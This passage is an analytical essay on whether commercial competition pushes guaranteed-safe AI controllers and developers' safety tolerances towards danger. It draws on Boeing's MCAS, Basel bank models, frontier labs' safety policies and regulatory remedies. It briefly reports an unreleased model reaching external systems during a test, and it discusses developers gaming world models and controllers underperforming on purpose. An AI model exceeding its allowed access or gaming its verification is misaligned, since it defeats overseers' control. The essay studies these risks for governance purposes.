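The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, other things being equal. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also depended on the player's own last move.

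The two researchers hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, so another experiment should check them. The volunteers also risked only their own setback, not harm to others, and had no boss, regulator or customers. The result about imitation still matters for the violation tolerance, because if developers mostly copy each other, warning them about the danger may do less than stopping the first one from loosening its limit.

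Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four strategies, two of which respond to the opponent's last move. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three groups, but it fits best when success has little influence on which strategies spread and players often switch strategies at random. It is therefore only modest evidence that competition selects for unsafe behaviour.

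### What became of ARIA's plan

Dalrymple's game was part of a plan to change how governments and companies compete over AI. Under the plan, ARIA would show that safe AI was practical, and once governments and companies agreed that it was, they would have a reason to cooperate. In June 2025 ARIA was still inviting bids for the programme's machine-learning strand, but by the end of the year it had stopped the selection and has since cancelled the strand.

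In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann says the programme changed direction because frontier AI progressed unexpectedly fast and because timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. It had hoped to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA says rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which can do serious harm as well as good, might not become openly available. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. It says its conviction in the programme's vision hasn't changed.

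ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before anyone could find out whether a certified controller would beat uncertified ones. It hasn't said that competition defeated the plan or that guaranteed-safe controllers performed too badly to sell, and it hasn't explained why consensus became less likely.

One possible explanation based on the game, which is my inference and not ARIA's, is that open availability adds players. In Dalrymple's most hopeful example, a player has to be 57 percent sure that its one rival will choose safe design. If there are five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the agreement by choosing mainstream development, each has to be about 89 percent likely to choose safe design. Faster progress could have had the opposite effect by helping researchers write proofs sooner, which would shorten T. ARIA became more pessimistic anyway, so the obstacle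 may have been something the game leaves out, such as the time governments take to agree.

Cybersecurity suits that situation because it doesn't need an agreement. A hospital that installs software with a proof of security is safer whether or not anyone else does the same. Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what AI developers and regulators believe is achievable, which was also the first step in Dalrymple's plan.

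## The argument that competition will keep raising the bar, premise by premise

ARIA's change of plan doesn't settle whether competition would turn a guaranteed-safe controller into a maximizer. The argument that it would has five premises.

1. Buyers reward performance above the bar.
2. The market drives out firms that settle for less.
3. Firms under pressure can change the numbers, or the model behind them.
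4. The bar rises faster than the best performance a safe controller can reach.
5. A controller close to that maximum is dangerous, even if it has passed verification.

If all five premises are true, competition will close the gap between the performance bar t and the feasible maximum V*(δ), and this will leave people worse off.

### What buyers pay for

In December 2010 Airbus began selling the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. By the following summer it had more than 1,000 orders and commitments. Airlines could already make money with the old A320, but fuel is one of their largest costs, and each tonne they save is worth the same amount no matter how much they have already saved.

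Airlines have not paid for speed in the same way. Their jets cruise about as fast as those of the 1960s. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown 15 to 20 percent faster, but dropped it the next year because airlines preferred lower running costs. Demand for speed had saturated, so manufacturers competed on fuel efficiency instead. Makers of grid controllers might similarly compete on cost.

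The argument also assumes that buyers keep at least part of the gain from a better controller. Suppose a better controller would cut a grid's yearly costs from £200 million to £170 million. If the regulator passes all of the saving to customers, the operator has no financial reason to pay for the controller. If the operator can keep a quarter of the saving, the controller is worth £7.5 million a year to it. An electricity trader keeps all its profit, so it would pay for every improvement.

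### Whether the market removes firms that settle for less

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select the firms that make positive profits, whatever their managers intended. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms that don't behave as if they were maximizing returns lose resources and eventually disappear, so economists may assume that the survivors maximize. Alchian's test is closer to a performance bar, since a firm only has to make a profit, though rivals affect how hard that is.

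Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and it fails if its capital runs out. Because investors prefer earlier payouts, a profit-maximizing firm builds up capital only to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Its reserves never exceed that level, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it.

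The table applies Dutta and Radner's formulas to two firms, a maximizer and a cautious firm. Each starts with £84 million and earns £10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of £20 million. Investors in both discount future income at 5 percent a year.

| | Profit maximizer | Cautious firm |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts | everything above £84 million of capital | £5 million a year |
| Value of the payouts to investors | £200 million | £94 million |
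| Chance of never failing | zero | 88% |

The cautious firm can raise money only if investors have nowhere better to put it. It offers them about £1.12 of value for each pound, and the maximizer offers more than twice that. Dutta and Radner show that some cautious firms do find funding if the most profitable opportunities are scarce. If new firms keep arriving, eventually nearly all the surviving firms are ones that don't maximize.

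This can take a long time. The maximizer in the example lasts about 120 years on average, or 26 years if the standard deviation of its earnings doubles. Both periods are too long to reassure a company that expects its rivals to overtake it next year.

The maximizers in this model also fail because they hold too little cash, not because their products are too good. A company could keep large reserves and still sell the most aggressively optimized controller on the market. Dutta and Radner studied competition for investment, and their preliminary results on competition for customers did not guarantee that profit maximizers would survive or that they would fail. They also mention an earlier model in which cautious firms became the majority while a few maximizers held most of the wealth. If that happened with AI, most suppliers could be careful while most controllers in use came from the few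 that were not.

Friedman's argument does work in one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to fund anything else. Software is closer to this case than aircraft or factories are, because a developer can copy its best controller for every customer at little cost. Certification would slow the copying, since each grid needs its own world model and proof. A supplier that settles for less than the best controller could therefore survive, but it could also lose most of its customers, and the fear of that is enough to pressure it.

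### How Boeing met a limit without meeting its purpose

Boeing came under this kind of pressure in 2011, when American Airlines, a loyal customer, was about to order 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft but chose the quicker option of putting larger engines on the 737. On the resulting aircraft, the 737 MAX, the engines sat further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

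Aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours applies only to failures that could destroy the aircraft. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's work but is manageable, may happen up to once in 100,000 hours. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counteract it within seconds. That assumption raised the permitted failure rate 10,000 times without changing the one-in-a-billion limit.

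Boeing had evidence against the assumption. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's assessment had also left out the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

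The committee listed pressure to compete with the A320neo among the causes. But we can't tell from one disaster how often competition has this effect, because congressional committees rarely investigate aircraft whose makers resisted such pressure.

### Banks that modelled their own risk

Bank lending provides better statistics. Since 2007, international rules known as Basel II have let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The rules aim for enough capital to cover the losses in all but one year in 1,000, which is a tolerance δ of 0.1 percent a year. The bank supplies the most important input, the probability that each borrower will default within a year (PD). In simplified form, the capital has to cover a default rate of

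Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − ρ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. The next table shows what happens if the true probability of default is 1 percent, ρ is 0.2 and the bank reports a lower figure.

| Reported PD | Default rate the capital covers | Real chance of larger losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.6% | once in 1,000 years |
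| 0.75% | 12.0% | once in 460 years |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | once in 180 years |

In every row, the bank complies with a limit of once in 1,000 years.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks did this. Regulators approved the new models one loan portfolio at a time, so two banks could lend to the same company while only one bank's estimate of the company's PD already affected that bank's capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the same thing, so their figures should have matched on average. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. For a typical loan, this cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

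The banks charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, so they probably knew that the loans were no safer. Estimates also tended to be lower at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain. If regulators had used actual default rates, the capital requirement for the loans under the new rules would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. Behn and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible, but their comparison of loans to the same firm in the same year rules out many of them.

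Later evidence is more reassuring. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) compared European banks' estimates for small and medium-sized businesses with defaults from 2017 to 2024. The estimates averaged 1.5 times the observed default rate, so banks overstated the risk on average. Under realistic assumptions, they understated it on about 3 percent of lending, and on 16.7 percent at most. That share had been falling, probably because banks had better data and added larger safety margins.

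Despite the average, about a tenth of banks made poor estimates, reporting half the observed default rate or less. The two studies also cover different countries, borrowers and years, so they can't show that the German banks' models improved. But they suggest that banks using their own models don't always understate risk.

A controller's developer could use the same method as Boeing and the banks, leaving δ unchanged but claiming a smaller error rate for the world model or dropping an awkward scenario from it. The developer would also have a strong reason to avoid a review like NESO's, which made the same grid look much riskier. Even an honest verifier would miss these changes, because it checks the controller against whatever model it receives.

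### Clauses that refer to competitors

Two leading AI developers have adopted rules that come close to letting them accept more risk because a rival has. Boeing and the banks had no such written permission. When OpenAI revised its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). It set four conditions: it would confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

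Suppose OpenAI's system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and a rival releases one with a 1 percent chance. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until its own risk was 0.9 percent, it would still be more careful than the rival, but the combined risk would rise from about 1.1 to 1.9 percent. The condition on overall risk should rule this out. However, OpenAI itself would assess the overall risk, and such risks are hard to measure. The condition may also change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework.

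*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic used to set required safeguards for each level of capability and promised to pause if it could not keep risk acceptable. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its commitments to delay depend on its rivals.

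| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable AI | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

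The table has no row for competitors that are close behind and careless, although competitive pressure would be greatest in that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a careful company which pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace, and loses its chance to do useful safety research. If its own system had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's had 5 percent, letting the rival get there first could be worse. But every company has a motive to believe that its rivals are more dangerous. Under the last two rows of the table, Anthropic could also become safer when competitors improve, so a relative tolerance can tighten as well as loosen.

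The contents of a safety standard can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its "ASL-3" security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it put the standard into effect for the first time. Anthropic said the dangers didn't depend on a few employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but someone who knew only that the company had met ASL-3 wouldn't have known that the standard had changed.

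### Small steps towards an accident

Firms can become unsafe without ever deciding to accept more danger, as the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers push to cut costs, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move an organisation away from bankruptcy and exhaustion and towards the limit of safe operation. People can usually see how much money or effort a precaution takes, but they may find out where the safety limit is only by crossing it.

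Suppose an operator starts with a risk of one disaster in 1,000 years and each year drops a minor precaution, raising the risk by 10 percent.

| Years of shortcuts | Current risk | Chance that nothing has gone wrong yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | once in 1,000 years | |
| 20 | once in 150 years | 94% |
| 40 | once in 22 years | 64% |

After 20 years, the operator will almost certainly have a perfect record, so the precautions will seem to have been unnecessary. Rasmussen noted that several layers of protection make the problem harder to see, because removing one has no visible effect as long as the others work. A guaranteed-safe controller would have such layers around its proof. Its operators might ignore a monitor that gave too many false alarms, or stop testing the backup controller. The system would then become less safe even though the proof was still valid.

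Behn and colleagues' data fit Rasmussen's account. Banks did not significantly cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules arrived, but the understatement was larger on loans they made afterwards, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Still, Rasmussen's account is a way of understanding accidents, such as the sinking of a ferry off Zeebrugge in 1987, and doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift. Organisations can also move back towards safety, especially after a frightening accident.

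### Whether the bar outruns the technology

If the feasible maximum starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent a year, and the bar starts at 80 and grows by 15 percent, the slack between them runs out in about five years. If the growth rates are swapped, the slack keeps widening. Manufacturers beat most of Japan's Top Runner targets, so a demanding relative bar doesn't have to catch up with the technology.

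How high the bar can rise depends on which products buyers can choose from. If the law allows only certified controllers, the bar may get close to V*(δ) but can't stay above it, because buyers can't keep demanding performance that no one can sell. If buyers can also choose uncertified AI, the bar can rise past anything a certified controller could achieve.

The size of that gap depends on how much safety measures slow a developer down. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin. Anthropic's policy gives an example of normal progress in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. At that rate, a developer with a 20 percent overhead in training would be only about a month behind (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 9 = 0.083 years). Kolly and Segerie expected Dalrymple's earlier plan to cause a much longer delay,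 because major developers would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. At the same ninefold rate, a company that stopped alone for a year would fall behind by a factor of nine.

A constant overhead causes a constant delay, but guaranteed-safe controllers risk a growing delay because proofs get harder as systems grow. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI could plausibly stay competitive with AI that has no guarantees, but no one has tested this in a real market.

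If developers can loosen δ to regain slack, a rising bar might lead to more frequent accidents instead of more extreme optimization.

### What the specification leaves out

If a specification and world model covered everything people cared about, a controller with the highest possible performance would be excellent. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that designers can achieve such coverage in open-ended settings. They expect a substantial gap between what people specify and what people intend, especially in unprecedented situations, which AI may itself create.

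A simple specification can still protect people from a lot. Kolly and Segerie repeat Dalrymple's example that keeping sound below 80 decibels will protect your hearing even if you know nothing about music. Dalrymple hoped that rules of this kind would keep a powerful AI safe for a few weeks, until people found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie thought it could be risky to rely on such rules for decades. If a situation the rules don't cover has a 0.1 percent chance of arising each week, the chance that it arises at least once is 0.4 percent over four weeks and 65 percent over 20 years.

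Raising the performance bar makes an omission from the specification more dangerous, even while some slack remains, because fewer ordinary controllers can meet the bar. The danger is much smaller when the controller has few ways to act and people can measure the results directly. But a trading system that earns as much as its specification permits may be manipulating a market in a way nobody considered when writing the specification.

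### Rivals that became safer

Airlines are the best evidence that competition and safety can improve together. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and other countries followed. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airlines competed on price, but regulators set the safety rules and investigators studied every major crash.

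This shows that a tolerance can hold, and even tighten, while firms compete hard, but not what would happen if the firms wrote the rules. Nancy Rose found in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) that less profitable American airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents, so financial pressure may have mattered even under regulation. Airlines also had decades of crashes to learn from.

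More recently, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's driverless taxis had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. By this measure they are between five and six times as safe, slightly better than the four to five times that people in the driverless-car survey wanted. The figure comes from Waymo, and the distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths, since American drivers would cause only about three over 270 million miles.

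In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, although it said no collisions or injuries had resulted. Waymo's good average record had not prevented a failure in an unusual situation. A verified controller could fail in the same way if its world model left out road closures, and the proof would not reveal the omission. The case also shows that a regulator can restrict a commercially successful system before anyone is hurt.

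OpenAI has delayed products for safety reasons. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

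So a company in a close race will sometimes enforce its own limit even when this causes a delay. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay may have been only a month or so. We can't infer from this what the company would do if the next problem took a year to fix. The limit was also a standard for test results, not backed by a proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases a goal and accepts that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

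Anthropic went further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

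At a ninefold yearly rate of progress, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would forgo about 29 percent growth in effective scale. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, so it probably gave up much less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The decision is good evidence that competition doesn't force every company to go as fast as it can. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were both among the leaders, and in race models, leaders can be more cautious than companies that are trying to catch up. Neither case involved a buyer who could choose between a certified controller and a cheaper uncertified one.

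### Where the argument holds

The weakest premise is that the market drives cautious firms out, but the argument doesn't need it, because losing customers is enough to create pressure. The best-supported premise is that firms can make a fixed limit easier to meet by changing the assumptions behind it. Boeing and the German banks both did this, and regulators judged both using assumptions the firms had supplied. The most uncertain premise is that the bar will rise beyond what safe technology can meet, since that depends on how the effort required for proofs grows.

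The argument is therefore much stronger for some controllers than for others. It is strong for an electricity trader that keeps all its profit, can buy uncertified AI, and uses a world model written by the seller. The trader will keep wanting better performance, the seller can make the model more favourable, and the specification may miss ways of manipulating the market. The argument is weaker for a grid operator with a fixed cost target if the regulator controls the world model and allows only certified controllers. The operator gains little from exceeding the target, and its supplier can't quietly change the assumptions. Even without competitors, though, the operator could still drift towards an accident by neglecting its monitors and backups.

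## Rules and institutions that could hold the numbers in place

A developer that writes its own world model can meet a fixed tolerance by assuming that a danger won't occur. A regulator could prevent this by controlling the model. Other rules could limit a fleet's total risk, remove the reward for extreme performance or make developers pay for accidents. Most of these rules have precedents in other industries, where companies and sometimes countries have looked for ways around them.

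### A world model the developer doesn't control

An independent body could build or audit one model of the grid and require every developer to prove its controller safe against it. The violation tolerance δ would then mean the same thing for every developer, and someone with no commercial stake would estimate the model's error rate ε.

Florida similarly audits the computer models that insurers use to justify home insurance prices based on hurricane risk. A state commission has done this since 1995. It accepts models from seven suppliers, according to Insurance Journal. In May 2007 it rejected one from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), whose earlier forecasts insurers had used to raise coastal prices. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007) reported that the commission approved a revised version, which predicted hurricanes over the next five years from the average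 number since 1900.

So an auditor can overrule an industry's preferred assumption. But the commission's own assumption would be wrong if hurricanes were becoming more common, and every insurer would then share the mistake. Accepting several models reduces that danger but lets companies choose among them. Suppose a grid regulator accepted seven models whose risk estimates varied around the true risk with a standard deviation of 20 percent. A developer who always picked the lowest estimate would report a risk about 27 percent too low on average. Requiring developers to report the average of all seven would remove that bias.

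Bank regulators chose a compromise. Banks had understated risk in their own models, but those models can also be more accurate than a standard formula. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) therefore introduced an "output floor". A bank adds up its assets, weighting each by its risk, and the total determines how much capital it needs. Under the floor,

total that counts = the larger of (bank's total) and (72.5% of the standard formula's total).

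Suppose the developer's model gives a grid controller a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a violation, and the regulator's simpler model gives it 2 percent. The figure used to judge the controller would be 1.45 percent, so it would fail a tolerance of 1 percent.

The floor limits what a bank can gain from a favourable model. But once a bank is at the floor, only the standard formula affects its capital requirement, so it can earn more by choosing loans that are riskier than the formula recognises. A developer could likewise tune a controller to exploit gaps in the regulator's simple model.

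Competition between countries has been more of a problem for the floor. It was originally due to take full effect in January 2027. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that by October 2025 it applied in some form in about 80 percent of member jurisdictions. But KPMG's *Basel 3.1* now gives 2030 for full effect in Britain and 2032 in the EU. Britain's regulator postponed the wider reforms because of uncertainty about American plans and "competitiveness and growth considerations", according to Global Trade Review's *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1*.

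In March 2026 American regulators proposed to drop the floor for banks' trading risks, although they had fought hard to include it in the international deal (*US blows the floors off Basel III*). Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, voted against the plan and pointed out in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026) that it would turn the standard formula from a floor into a cap. The table shows the difference for a bank whose only risk is trading and whose standard total is 100.

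| Bank's own total | Counts under the floor | Counts under the US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

Barr feared a "race to the bottom". The next day, Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported calls for Europe to follow the US. By November the EU was considering several ways to weaken the output floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would cut requirements most by 2033.

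Bowman (2026), the central bank's head of supervision, defended the American plan in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, noting that it would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, which makes up most of a typical bank's risk. That is stricter than a floor and fairly answers the concern about model manipulation. But by Barr's figures, the package and related changes to stress tests would still lower the largest banks' core capital requirements by 4.8 percent. A shared world model for AI could face the same pressure if each country's regulator worried about developers elsewhere.

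### A risk budget for the whole fleet

A regulator could set a total allowed risk for all copies of a controller and divide it by the number of copies. In the earlier example with policies A and B, where the best achievable score is 100 + 30,000δ, the regulator might allow the whole fleet one violation in ten years.

| Copies in use | Yearly δ for each copy | Best achievable score |
|---|---|---|
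| 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 115 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 103 |
| 10,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100.3 |

Each copy sold tightens the limit on all the others, so if buyers insist on a score of 103, the developer has to stop at 1,000 copies or improve its technology. This weakens the winner-takes-most reward that makes racing attractive.

Without such a budget, a fleet of satellites can pose far more risk than the limit allows for each one. The American limit on the risk that a falling satellite will hurt someone is 1 in 10,000, and Starlink notes that it applies to a single uncontrolled object. In 2000 Motorola was planning to destroy the satellites of Iridium, a bankrupt phone company. Ailor (2020) reports a risk of about 1 in 18,500 for each satellite, which was within the limit, but 1 in 249 for all 74 together. Keeping the whole fleet within 1 in 10,000 would have required a risk of about 1 in 740,000 per satellite.

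Fleets are now far larger. The FAA's *Report to Congress Reentry Disposal of Satellites* (2023) estimated that debris from large constellations could injure or kill 0.6 people a year by 2035. SpaceNews reported that this figure assumes pieces of Starlink satellites reach the ground. If the satellites burn up completely, as SpaceX says they do, the added risk is minimal. A risk budget for a fleet therefore still needs a model that both the regulator and the operator accept.

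In 2020 the FCC, which licenses satellites in the United States, asked for views on the collision risk of whole satellite systems. Communications Daily (2024) reported that companies were still divided. Eutelsat/OneWeb supported a limit on each company's total risk, but Telesat said this would needlessly affect the design of constellations. The National Space Society objected that the safety rules for a satellite would depend on who operated it. A limit on the total does have that effect, but people on the ground are exposed to the total risk.

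A company could get around its risk budget by splitting into two, each with its own budget. Even without such splits, ten competitors with separate budgets could together create ten times the intended risk. A national budget would avoid this, but the regulator would have to divide it among rivals, perhaps by auction. Giving it all to existing suppliers would protect them from newcomers, including safer ones.

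### Ceilings on performance and scope

A regulator could also put an upper limit on the performance bar. An aspiration interval does this inside the controller, but a payment rule can do it from outside. Ofgem uses such a rule for undersea electricity cables to other countries. If a cable's revenue falls below a floor, consumers top it up, and if revenue exceeds a cap, the owner hands back the excess.

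Suppose a grid operator keeps a quarter of what it saves by cutting its annual costs below £210 million, but gets nothing extra for cutting them below £180 million. The most it can earn is £7.5 million a year, so it has no reason to pay more for a controller optimized aggressively enough to push costs below £180 million. Unlike a ban on costs below that level, this rule lets customers keep any further savings that come easily.

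Companies can evade a ceiling by hiding how well their products perform. At the end of the 1980s, Japanese carmakers agreed not to sell cars at home with more than 280 horsepower. Several models officially had exactly 280, but enthusiasts who tested them often measured more. Foreign carmakers hadn't joined the agreement, and the Japanese industry dropped it in 2004. A voluntary ceiling on AI would be similarly fragile if buyers could import a better controller.

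Limits on scope are easier to check. A regulator can check whether a controller has any connection to the electricity market, but may struggle to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming. A developer could still sell separate narrow controllers for batteries, power stations and trading that together do what the rule was meant to prevent, so the specification would have to cover their combined effects.

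### Certificates that expire

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest issuing certificates for a fixed period, which would limit how old a world model can get. If the grid has a 5 percent chance each year of changing enough to make the model misleading, the chance is 23 percent over a five-year certificate and 40 percent over a ten-year one.

Florida's approvals of hurricane models expire. In a 2025 letter, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepted a new software version of the RMS model only after experts had agreed that it worked the same way as the old one, and the acceptance still ended on November 1, 2025. The commission's 2025 rules also provide for experts to inspect models on site and for suppliers to deal with differences discovered after approval. AI developers would face the same problem these rules address, since a small software update can invalidate a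 safety proof.

Renewing a model can change its estimates considerably. When the commission's experts audited another supplier's model in 2025, its updates had raised estimated hurricane losses across the state by 20.1 percent. The supplier's customers had little reason to object, because insurers can use higher estimates to justify higher prices. A controller's developer would have reason to resist such an update, because it could lose its certificate if the estimated risk rose. An independent body would therefore have to update the risk model.

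The main weakness of expiry dates is that a regulator may not dare to enforce them. After ten years with an AI controller, a grid might have few people left who could run it by hand, and switching the controller off could be more dangerous than renewing a doubtful certificate. Developers would know this, so the threat of expiry would be credible only if the operator kept a backup controller ready and used it regularly, which costs money even when nothing is wrong.

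### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law makes developers pay for violations but lets them choose δ. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, a developer that had to pay for all the harm from a violation would choose C. If the law capped its payment at half the harm, it would choose B, which is five times as likely as C to cause a violation.

In most countries with nuclear power, a plant's operator is strictly liable for accidents, meaning it must pay even if nobody was careless, and it must have insurance or other funds ready. In return, the law usually caps what the operator owes. American operators carry about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

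When companies share the costs of one another's accidents, each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. AI developers who shared accident costs might likewise report a careless rival instead of copying it.

The Fukushima accident in 2011 shows that compulsory insurance can cover only a small part of the damage. Japan didn't cap the operator's liability, but it required only ¥120 billion of cover for each site. That was about 1 percent of the compensation, which has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the operator could pay only with government support. A developer can also avoid liability deliberately by putting a risky controller in a subsidiary with few assets, and compulsory insurance prevents this only up to the insured amount.

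In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. If one in 1,000 failures of some kind would cause £100 billion of harm, more than any company could pay, the developer would owe an extra £100 million for each lesser failure. It would then pay for the risk while it still had money. But a court would have to estimate the one-in-1,000 probability, and the first failure might be the catastrophe.

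### Agreements between rivals who distrust each other

These national rules don't bind developers in other countries. Dalrymple and colleagues think proof certificates could help, because rivals could check each other's systems against a shared specification with very little trust. They compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries ratified partly because they could verify that others weren't diverting nuclear activities to military use. ARIA once hoped for something similar. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) discussed joint working groups and funding with other countries, and its call for social research that year suggested the programme's tools could be the basis of a "global assurance mechanism".

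Under such an agreement, two countries might settle on a world model, a specification and a tolerance. Each would give the other a certificate for its controller, and both would run a simple program to check the proofs, ideally without revealing how the controllers work.

The certificate would still have to apply to the controller that is actually running. As Ammann puts it, an outsider needs good reason to trust that a proof concerns the system in question "and not some other system". Secure chips could report a digital fingerprint of the software they run, provided both countries trusted the chips.

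It is harder to show that no uncertified system is running elsewhere, because a certificate only proves what one system does. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq. They regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors now distinguish between whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Proof certificates can help show that a declaration about AI systems is correct, but to check that it is complete, inspectors would have to look for undeclared data centres, chips and electricity use.

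Small projects would be hard to find this way. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is Anthropic's figure, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. A finished model is also much easier to copy and move than enriched uranium.

Certificates could still make cooperation more likely. In Dalrymple's more optimistic example, a player had to be 57 percent sure that its rival would choose safe design in order to cooperate. If certificates removed all doubt about the rival's declared systems, a player that was 80 percent sure the rival had no secret ones would meet that threshold, but not the 87 percent required in his less optimistic example.

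### What a proof costs

All these rules are easier to keep if proofs are cheap. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers can spread much of the cost over many systems, because once researchers have good specifications and proof methods, checking the next system should cost much less. With testing, developers have to pay for a thorough set of tests again for each new AI, which tempts them to cut corners.

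The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel reported in 2009 that the proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. About nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that others could reuse, and the team expected a similar proof to take only six in total. Ammann plans to make most of ARIA's tools freely available, which could save others work in the same way. This matters because no single company wants to pay for tools that its rivals will use.

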